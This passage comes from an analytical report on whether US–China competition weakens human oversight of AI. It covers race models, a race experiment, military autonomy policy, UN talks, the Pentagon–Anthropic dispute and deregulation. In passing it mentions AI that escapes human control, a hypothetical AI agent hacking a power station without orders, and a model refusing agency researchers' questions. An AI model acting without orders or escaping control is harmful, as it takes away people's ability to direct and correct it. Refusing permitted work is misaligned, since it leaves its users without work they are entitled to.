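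*Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, adds that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. In the two-team formula, this could cancel the safety benefit of a larger lead. If doubling a country's lead from 0.2 to 0.4 also doubles enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, its safety level stays at 0.5. If the rival also works harder, the lead may not grow at all.

The size of the lead may also be hard to measure. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Some analysts they cite think espionage would soon wipe out any advantage. A government that can't tell whether it is two years or two months ahead will find it hard to decide how much of its lead it can give up.

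Supporters of racing can reply that all this assumes a rival who might stop. If China is already racing and would continue, the United States gains nothing by pausing alone, as the last column of the table shows. The dispute therefore depends more on what China is doing and how it would respond than on game theory. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, which favours trying for an agreement first. The case for a lead is stronger when a country already has one and intends to slow down than when it would have to start a race to get one.

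### A race game played for money

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han had people play an AI race game. The game resembles an earlier model by Han and others, *To regulate or not* (2019), in which careless developers move faster but risk a setback that hurts only themselves.

The researchers recruited 471 adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 340 completed the experiment. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test of the rules. The average age was 28, and 44% of participants were South African. Everyone who finished received £2, plus up to £5 depending on the results.

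Each participant played a company in a race against one anonymous competitor. In every round, both chose to develop their technology safely or unsafely, under these rules:

- A safe choice moved the company forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half.
- Two safe players earned 1 unit each in the round, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6.
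- The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, there was a 20% chance after each round that it would end, which gives an average of nine rounds.
- The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2. Players who tied got 50 units each.
- The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The more often the winner had been unsafe, the likelier this was, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the participant's group.

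The next table gives a player's expected earnings, in units, over an average race if both players make the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Both unsafe | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Against a rival who was always safe, a single unsafe choice in nine rounds was enough to win, although being unsafe in every round was a poor strategy at the two higher risks. One unsafe choice carried only a 10% risk of a setback even in the 90% group, and it raised expected earnings from 59 units to about 99. Players gained by being slightly less safe than their rivals, much like the two teams in Armstrong's race.

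From the second round on, people made the unsafe choice 56% of the time, both when the maximum risk was 60% and when it was 90%. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose more safely at 90%. They had also predicted that people's attitude to risk would influence how often they were unsafe. Participants had first chosen between six gambles, from a certain 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70, but this choice didn't predict how they raced.

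After seeing these results, the researchers added the group with a maximum risk of 10%. Its members acted unsafely 64% of the time, significantly more often than the other groups. But they took part later, and about 70% of them were South African, compared with 23% of the group with a maximum risk of 60%. The difference was no longer significant once the analysis controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

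Fernández Domingos and Han got their more interesting findings from analyses they had not planned in advance. The clearest concerned imitation. A player's odds of acting unsafely were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so, enough to raise a 50% chance to 70%. Some of this may reflect differences between pairs, since in a careless pair each player's last move predicts the other's next one even if neither is reacting. In a model that allows for such differences, the estimate was less than half as large and just missed statistical significance.

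They also found that people who fell behind were more likely to be unsafe, and they put this result in the title, but the evidence for it is weak. In one version of the analysis, when both players had just been safe, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when they left out each player's first choice (p = 0.113). Among players who had just been unsafe, however, those who were ahead were slightly more likely to be unsafe again. In simpler versions that did not separate these cases, players who were ahead also made slightly more unsafe choices, though not significantly.

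The paper's explanation, that falling behind makes people take risks, may well be right, and the formal models would predict it. But to confirm it, researchers would have to predict the effect in advance and find it again in a new experiment. They would also need a comparison group that develops the technology without a rival. Everyone in this experiment had a competitor, so the results can't show that competition itself made people less careful. The Future of Life Institute paid for part of Han's work.

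### From players to states

The participants were online workers deciding alone within two minutes, for a few pounds. A president who considers dropping a safety law has advisers, months to decide and far more to lose. Lawmakers, courts and companies can also block the decision. This may make a state slower than a participant to copy a rival's carelessness, but also slower to return to safety afterwards.

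The stakes differ in who is harmed as well as in size. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the careless winner. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that Armstrong and colleagues instead assumed a disaster harms everyone equally. Real AI accidents fall between these extremes. A faulty loan program mostly harms the bank's own customers, so the bank's government has good reason to regulate it whatever other countries do. An AI that escaped human control could harm any country. The models that find the greatest pressure to race therefore apply at most to this second kind of danger and to frontier AI.

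The firms in the economic models care about profits. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but they observe that restraint would be easier if competitors also counted the losses to society. A government that answers to its citizens should count more of those losses than a company does. It may also value military superiority more than any company values market share, which would make restraint harder. No one has measured which effect is stronger, and the values of e and C for an actual government are guesses.

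States can also negotiate, inspect each other's facilities, threaten sanctions or sabotage a data centre, none of which the game allowed. Some of these actions would help states trust each other and others would make a race more violent, so it isn't clear whether the experiment overstates or understates the danger between states.

Most of the models treat safety as a single quantity that one decision-maker controls, so they can't be used to predict which form of oversight would weaken first. They do suggest another sign that rivalry is weakening oversight, which is that governments would be more willing to keep a rule if the competitor had to obey it too.

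## Military policy and leaders' statements on human control of force

Competition threatens human control most directly in war, where a delay of seconds can be fatal. The American and Chinese governments both say that people must stay in control of force, but each defines that control loosely enough to keep almost any weapon it wants. It is hard to establish what their leaders agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026, because the only source for a specific pledge on military AI is Bessent's interview with CNBC.

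### Why waiting for a person can lose a battle

Suppose a missile flying just above the sea at a kilometre per second appears over a warship's horizon, 25 kilometres away, giving the crew 25 seconds to shoot it down. If eight missiles arrive together and an officer needs five seconds to approve each shot, she will still be approving the fifth shot when they hit. Navies have therefore used guns with an automatic mode for decades, and few people object because the guns mostly fire at missiles over open water.

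The same reasoning extends to attack. If one army's software can find and strike a rocket launcher in a minute while the other army waits ten minutes for an officer's approval, the slower army will lose its launchers first. Civilian regulators seldom face such deadlines. Jamming adds to the pressure to reduce human control, because a drone that has lost its radio link must either choose its own target or abort. The demand for more drones adds to it too, since an army that needs a pilot for every drone can't fly more drones than it has pilots.

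Human control can also shrink without any change in who gives the order, because officers have less time to examine each target when software generates targets faster. Jungherr and colleagues cite reports that American forces relied on AI to select targets in their 2026 air strikes on Iran, and that this let them hit an unprecedented number in a short time.

Armies have their own reasons to keep control of their weapons, because a weapon that fires on friendly troops or starts a battle nobody ordered is of little use to a commander. But a commander who would prefer more control may still give it up if the enemy has, much as the leading team in Armstrong and colleagues' model gives up safety when a rival is close behind.

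### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

The US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It doesn't ban such weapons. Its central rule is that designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

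In a 2018 paper for the UN talks in Geneva, American diplomats said "appropriate" was a flexible term and no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. They also distinguished judgment from manual control. Suppose a commander knows how a drone behaves, checks that an area contains enemy tanks and no civilians, and sends the drone there for two hours. She has exercised judgment over the use of force even if nobody sees the targets before the drone fires. The directive therefore doesn't require a person to approve each strike, and it sets no minimum time for considering one.

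It does impose other duties:

- Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts to it.
- The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions.
- Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before development and again before troops receive them.

Some weapons are exempt from this senior review, including supervised systems that defend a place or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other objects. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", which would presumably include a war with China.

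The directive is an internal policy, so a defence secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. Lawmakers have required the department to notify them within 30 days of any change and to report regularly on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves. Congress would therefore find out about a looser rule, but could block it only by passing a law.

### The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026

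Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, issued an AI strategy on 9 January 2026 that treats military AI as a race. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An aligned AI system does what its makers and users intend, so Hegseth was accepting some risk of unintended behaviour in order to get military AI sooner.

Under the strategy, the armed forces should be able to use the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release. One project develops AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. A new board can waive internal requirements that slow the adoption of AI, unless a statute imposes them. Contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use".

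Directive 3000.09 isn't a statute, but it is unclear whether the board could waive the reviews it requires. Even if the board can't, officials now have to reconcile the directive's requirement for realistic testing with a 30-day deadline. A model that helps choose targets needs much more testing than a chatbot that summarises reports, which may need little.

Of all the American policy documents, this strategy comes closest to the process that the arms-race argument predicts. In it, Hegseth declares a race, says that speed matters more than reliability, and orders his staff to remove obstacles. The strategy doesn't show that troops have less control over any particular weapon than they had a year earlier. Hegseth also cut other internal rules that he considered bureaucratic, so he might have wanted many of these changes even without a rival.

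### China's narrow definition

China has supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons since 2018, which makes its position sound stricter than the American one. But its diplomats wanted to ban only the use of these weapons, not their development, and they defined them very narrowly. In a paper for the Geneva talks that year, they listed five characteristics:

- The weapon is lethal.
- No person intervenes or controls it at any point while it carries out its task.
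- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and injures regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It can learn from its surroundings and extend its own abilities beyond what people expect.

In 2022 China used the same five characteristics to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It called other autonomous weapons acceptable if they remain under human control, if people can suspend them at any time and if they can comply with the laws of war.

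Most analysts think a weapon must have all five characteristics to meet the definition. Under that reading, a drone that finds and kills soldiers by itself would be acceptable as long as its operator could call it back. People in all nine countries in Jungherr and colleagues' survey rated a similar use of AI lowest. Hardly any general would want a weapon that can't be stopped and attacks indiscriminately, so a ban on such weapons would barely restrict China's army.

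China's requirement that people can always suspend a weapon could matter more because, applied strictly, it would prevent the Chinese army from using a drone that keeps choosing targets after jammers have cut its radio link. The American directive would allow such a drone if senior officials had approved it and it stayed within its intended time and area. However, China doesn't publish a military directive as detailed as the American one, so outsiders can't tell whether its army follows the principle its diplomats defend.

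### UN votes and the Geneva talks

In December 2023 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, expressing concern about an arms race and asking the secretary-general to collect states' views. The United States was among the 152 countries in favour, Russia and India voted against, and China abstained. In November 2025 the United States joined Russia in voting against a new resolution. Its vote changed after Trump returned to office, and his administration distrusts international rules on many subjects, so the change isn't good evidence that fear of China had grown.

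Countries have also discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The treaty restricts mines and incendiary weapons, and in 1995 it banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them widely. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

The convention's review conference ran in Geneva from 16 November 2026 into the early hours of 21 November. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The conference did not adopt their proposal. Instead, it gave government experts two years to "elaborate" an international instrument and recommend whether it should be legally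 binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations.

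The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules. Russia's procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled that week. Russia is fighting a war in which both sides use increasingly autonomous drones, so it may worry less about falling behind in a long-term competition than about losing a weapon it needs now.

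But Ukraine needs autonomous weapons just as badly, and was among the countries that supported or were open to a binding protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). A desperate contest evidently doesn't force a government to reject every limit. Ukraine may expect a protocol to bind Russia too, or count on the war ending before the talks do.

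The 163 states could negotiate a treaty elsewhere without the objectors, as countries did to ban landmines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China have not joined that treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might create a stigma against using them, but it wouldn't bind the armies with the most advanced AI.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Hegseth's demand for "any lawful use" led to an open conflict with Anthropic, one of four American AI companies that had signed Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. During negotiations over the use of its Claude models, Anthropic asked to exclude two uses, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

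*US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho, quotes the company's reasons for objecting to fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic did not think that current frontier models were "reliable enough to be used in fully autonomous weapons", and it feared for both soldiers and civilians. This objection depended on the state of the technology, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, granted that such weapons might one day be essential to national defence. Anthropic objected to mass surveillance on principle, as a violation of fundamental rights.

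A Pentagon spokesman replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. On this account, the two sides disagreed less about what the military should do than about who should decide. The Pentagon argued that the law and elected leaders set the limits on military action, and that no company should be able to overrule a commander. Anthropic could answer that those limits were weaker than the Pentagon suggested. Directive 3000.09 permits fully autonomous weapons after review, so "any lawful use" would include them.

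On 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk, which lets the government keep a supplier's products out of its systems. Hegseth formally applied the label on 3 March under two laws, and courts have ruled differently on each.

In August, a federal judge in California rejected the designation under one of the laws. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that she called it "unlawful retaliation". She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the government had punished the company for speaking publicly about AI policy.

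On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, two to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic once objected that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that soldiers could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority found this fear reasonable and held that the law can apply to a supplier without hostile intentions. The dissenting judge thought the law applies only to suppliers with such intentions.

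According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could, in theory, send updates. Any company that maintains its own software could present the same risk.

In October, Anthropic asked the court to reconsider. By mid-November its challenge was still pending, the California ruling stood, and the Pentagon could still remove Claude from its systems and tell contractors to do the same.

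OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems. OpenAI said that its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force, so Anthropic's limits may have partly survived. But a developer's refusal is a weak safeguard when the customer can choose among eight competitors.

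This competition is between American companies, and rivalry with China is a less certain cause of the dispute. Hegseth's strategy justified "any lawful use" by the need to win a race, but the California judge's finding of retaliation suggests a motive unrelated to China. Seventeen former national security officials, including Avril Haines and Jake Sullivan, cited the rivalry in Anthropic's defense. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argued that the ruling could make the government lose access to advanced AI while it competes with China, and would discourage developers from adopting safeguards.

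### From nuclear weapons to an incident channel

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the pledge in their published accounts of the meeting. It didn't cover the software that detects a missile launch or advises a president, although a false alarm from such software could lead a person to order a nuclear strike.

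Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026. Xi urged that AI remain "under human control" while Trump resisted curbs, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two leaders agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Both governments confirmed that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

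Such a channel could prevent an accidental war. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power station without orders, Washington could warn Beijing before Chinese officers concluded that it was an attack. But the channel doesn't oblige anyone to keep a person in control before an incident happens. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to report. Two months later, officials still hadn't settled the details, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

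Bessent's aims for the dialogue were broader. In a speech on 10 November, quoted by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He didn't mention weapons in this passage.

### Three accounts of Shenzhen

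Bessent described the Shenzhen agreement on 20 November, the day after the meeting. AsiaOne quotes three versions of it from the same interview:

- Humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

These promises differ in scope. The first would cover every military decision that AI makes, down to a single drone's choice of target. The second would let machines act alone in anything short of a major action. The third covers only the launch of a major operation, so a general could approve an invasion and then let thousands of drones choose their own targets.

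Xinhua's account, as reported by Global Times, is less specific. Xi said that China and the United States "should strengthen communication and coordination" against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The proposal covers AI in general, with no mention of weapons or an agreement. Xi had used much the same phrase in Washington in September, so his repeating it in Shenzhen isn't evidence of a new pledge.

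At a press conference on 20 November, Trump said he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. He also said "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

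The presidents of China, Russia and the United States issued one joint text in Shenzhen, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives in full. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and also addressed refined petroleum and the International Criminal Court, but they did not mention AI.

| Date | Commitment or proposal | Does it concern weapons? | Who stated it |
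|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nuclear weapons only | Both governments |
| 26 September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents and a dialogue | Not specifically | Both governments |
| 19 November 2026 | AI should always remain under human control | Not specifically | Xi, according to Xinhua |
| 19 November 2026 | A dialogue on nuclear risks | Yes, but not AI | China, Russia and the United States |
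| 20 November 2026 | No autonomy for "major military actions" | Yes | Bessent, on CNBC |
| 20 November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" | Unspecified | Trump, at a press conference |

Bessent may well have reported the conversation accurately. He took part in the preparations, and leaders often agree privately on things that their staff write down later. But nobody can hold China to an American official's televised statement, and Bessent's wording is ambiguous about what the United States promised.

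Trump's APEC speech against "globalist" regulation is compatible with Bessent's account. In the same speech, A News reports, he called SI "almost completely good" but said that it had "bad elements" that people must manage carefully, and the next day he described the guardrails as a matter for "the two of us". But the speech makes it unlikely that his government will turn the Shenzhen agreement into a treaty open to other countries. Hours after Bessent's interview, American diplomats in Geneva were still opposing binding rules on autonomous weapons.

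### What "major" leaves out

Neither government has defined a major military action. A nuclear strike or an invasion obviously qualifies, but a drone attack on one truck, a cyberattack on a radar station or a ship's automatic defence against missiles probably doesn't. Yet fast machines have the greatest advantage in small, quick engagements like these. Such an engagement could also start a war, for example if an unmanned Chinese boat fired at an unmanned American one near Taiwan and both sides' systems responded before anyone had called a superior.

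The word "involved" is also vague. An officer who has four seconds to approve a strike is involved, and so is a commander who switches on a drone and leaves it unattended, but neither necessarily has meaningful human control.

The Shenzhen agreement, as Bessent described it, is loose enough that the United States and China could keep it without cancelling a weapon or changing a rule. Under existing US policy, Directive 3000.09, a person exercises judgment before an autonomous weapon goes into action, and China already considers a weapon acceptable if people can suspend it.

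Verification would be difficult even with a precise text. Satellites can count missile silos, but human control may be only a software setting. An update could let a drone that once waited for an operator's approval choose its own targets, without changing how it looks. Records of who approved each strike would help, but armies would be reluctant to show them to a rival because they reveal how a weapon works and how quickly its operators react. Outsiders can more easily check official policy, such as whether either country publishes the agreement, writes it into its directives or supports a binding instrument in Geneva by 2028.

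### Whether agreement between rivals counts against the thesis

Bessent said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". If he is right, two rivals have agreed on human control while still competing, and the claim that rivalry weakens such control is wrong or at least too simple.

The nuclear pledge is the better evidence for his view. It is specific, both governments published it, and both have strong reasons to keep it. A machine that launched missiles after a false alarm would get its own country destroyed. Waiting for a person to decide is also less of a disadvantage in nuclear war than in a drone battle, because submarines can survive a first strike and retaliate later. Rivals can evidently agree to keep people in control when a mistake would ruin both and delay gives the other side little advantage.

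The incentives are different for ordinary weapons, because a mistake kills fewer people, perhaps mostly on the other side, while a delay may lose the engagement. If rivalry erodes human control, it should do so with these weapons first. Bessent's word "major" excludes most of them, so the Shenzhen agreement hardly tests whether this happens. A promise to require human approval for every drone strike would be a real test, because the side that kept it more faithfully would be at a disadvantage.

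Rivalry may also have produced the agreements that do exist. The United States and China want a channel for discussing incidents because each fears what the other's AI might do. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis nearly led to war. The hotline helped the two governments avoid accidents, but it didn't stop them from building tens of thousands more nuclear weapons.

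## Cases where competition was cited when oversight changed

Since 2025, governments and companies have loosened some kinds of AI oversight and tightened others, and a competitor was often cited. That alone proves little, so judging a case also requires knowing which form of oversight changed, whether the competitor was foreign, what else could explain the decision, and what happened next.

### Abiri's argument and the reply to it

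Abiri thinks the arms-race argument harms every country that acts on it. Both sides drop safeguards to stay ahead, so both end up with more dangerous technology and neither gains much. He calls this "mutually assured deregulation", after the Cold War's mutually assured destruction.

In Abiri's account, the argument about competition with China blocks regulation by turning an ordinary policy choice into a question of national survival. A lawmaker who proposes an audit requirement has to answer the charge that she is helping China. She may decide to wait until China binds its own developers, while Chinese officials wait for the United States to do the same. The same caution weakens international agreements. Abiri finds only one binding commitment in the declaration from Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, a commitment to meet again.

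Abiri sees a milder case in China. In the final 2023 measures on generative AI, regulators dropped a plan to make companies obtain a licence before launching a service, but kept the security assessments and political content rules. He interprets the change as an attempt to keep development fast. He admits that the evidence is more circumstantial than in the United States because Chinese officials deliberate in secret.

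Much of Abiri's case depends on how quickly a lead disappears. In January 2024 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models. By February 2025 the lead had fallen to 1.7%, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power and nearly twelve times as much private investment. Abiri attributes the catch-up to falling costs, openly published models and researchers changing employers. If a lead lasts only months, a country that gives up safeguards for it is left with permanent risks after the benefit is gone.

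These figures stop in early 2025, and some probably exaggerate the convergence. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the gap shrank from 17.5 points to 0.3 in a year. But by then the best models were scoring close to the maximum, so a stronger model could not have scored much higher.

Abiri also argues that the country that takes these risks suffers from them itself. He expects cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation first, then help for people who want to make biological weapons, and eventually AI that its developers can't control.

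Abiri's opponents consider losing the lead the greater danger. The Republican senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without "European-style regulations". Dario Amodei made the argument more carefully to the Senate in 2023. He warned of "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security from AI within two or three years, but said that an American pause would hand power to adversaries "who do not share our values". Amodei therefore agreed with Abiri that AI was dangerous, but he objected to a pause, which is a much bigger demand than an audit. One can accept his argument and still support many of the rules Abiri wants.

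Fast catch-up is also a problem for Abiri's argument. If Chinese developers can match an American model within months, American rules keep a dangerous ability from criminals only until a foreign model without safeguards appears. The leader can still use those months to prepare. In April 2026 Anthropic said its Claude Mythos Preview had uncovered thousands of software vulnerabilities. It limited the model to selected organisations, about 200 by June, according to NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026). The short lead was useful only because Anthropic restricted access, which gave these organisations time to look for flaws and repair them before attackers had a similar tool.

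Abiri accepts that dropping safeguards might be rational if a year of superiority brought a decisive advantage. He and his opponents disagree mainly about whether it would.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 AI experts in late 2025 to judge 24 risks. "Competitive dynamics", in which a race leads developers or states to release unsafe systems, tied for the highest severity score, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts saw a 16.6% chance that it would cause a catastrophe, such as a million deaths, within five years. They put the chance below 10% if practical countermeasures were taken. Because the definition covered both companies and states, the rating doesn't show whether the experts worried more about rivalry between countries or between companies.

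### American deregulation and the campaign against state laws

Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025, which weakened state oversight of frontier AI. The White House called the order's requirements "onerous" and said they would threaten American technological leadership. But the Republican Party had already promised the repeal in its July 2024 platform, saying the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas, so Trump would probably have revoked it even if China had no AI industry.

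The campaign against state AI laws cited competition with China more openly. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year moratorium on such laws warned that the United States would lose the arms race without it. After the Senate rejected the moratorium, Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 that referred to a race with "adversaries" and set up a Justice Department task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The order also cut off states with "onerous" laws from part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

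In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting parts of laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to do this.

Colorado reduced its oversight of AI in May 2026, when Governor Jared Polis replaced the state's 2024 AI law with one based on notices. EPIC says the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI had sued over the old law, though no court had ruled. Their lawsuits may have contributed to the change, but Polis also had his own doubts about the law. Kraus reports in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (2025) that Polis supported a federal moratorium on state laws months before Trump's order.

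In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that White House officials told the state senate's Republican leader in a February 2026 letter that they were "categorically opposed" to it. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Federal pressure probably helped kill it, but the quoted parts of the letter don't mention China. Fiefia has since beaten a sitting senator in a primary, and *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he will reintroduce the bill.

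In Congress, the proposed override has become steadily weaker:

- The 2025 moratorium would have lasted ten years.
- In June 2026 the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte suggested a three-year override in a draft, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
- Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers only in the areas that the bill itself regulates, such as outside audits.
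- On 19 November, after the Democrats' election victory, Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand.

Rivalry with China hardly faded during those 18 months, so the argument from rivalry evidently mattered less than who controlled Congress and how strongly the states resisted.

Companies also have reasons unrelated to China for wanting one national rulebook. A technology trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimated that overriding state laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through taxes on the growth it expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions.

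The administration's chip policy makes its fear of China look less sincere. In December 2025, the same month as the order against state laws, it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later stopped H200 shipments to China. Supporters can argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware, but it is still hard to believe that a reporting rule in Utah endangers the American lead if hundreds of thousands of advanced chips in China don't.

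Trump has also refused to add new safeguards. In September 2026, as AI executives were calling for a slower pace, he said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios. By early October he had also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Fear that China would cheat could explain his refusal to cooperate with it, but not why he would prefer his own judgement to an American law. A general dislike of regulation would explain that preference. He softened his refusal in Shenzhen in November by promising "joint guardrails" with Xi.

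### The EU's postponement

The European Union delayed companies' high-risk duties six days before the first deadline. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI moved the deadline for systems such as the bank's loan program from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the deadline for AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

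The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 mainly because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late and some member states had not yet appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission also wanted to reduce costs for European businesses, but it didn't cite a particular foreign rival as a reason for the delay.

Competition had influenced European attitudes for years, however. When France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties for general-purpose models in 2023, they wrote that Europeans needed a voice in the "global race of AI". Kraus notes that France had itself proposed extending the AI Act to such models 18 months earlier. Since then, ChatGPT had appeared and the French developer Mistral had raised €105 million. Mistral co-founder Cédric O, a former French minister, warned that the cost of complying with the Act "could kill"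 the company. The French government may have cared more about one national company than about a contest between blocs.

The Trump administration also lobbied against putting the Act into effect, and had threatened tariffs over foreign rules that it said discriminated against American companies. Such pressure is another way for rivalry to weaken oversight, since the EU might give up a rule to avoid a trade dispute even if it had no hope of building the world's strongest model.

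The EU's choice of which rules to delay fits the arms-race argument poorly. It postponed rules on loans, exams and hiring but kept the duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A government loosening its rules to win a race for superintelligence would have done the opposite. The amending law also added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material. The standards would have been late even if the EU had no rival.

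### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards became inadequate for its models' abilities. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

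Anthropic weakened developer oversight by giving up its promise to stop its own work, though it could still choose to stop. Its new policy relies instead on safety roadmaps and risk reports, so outsiders may understand the company's risks better even though it is less committed to acting on them.

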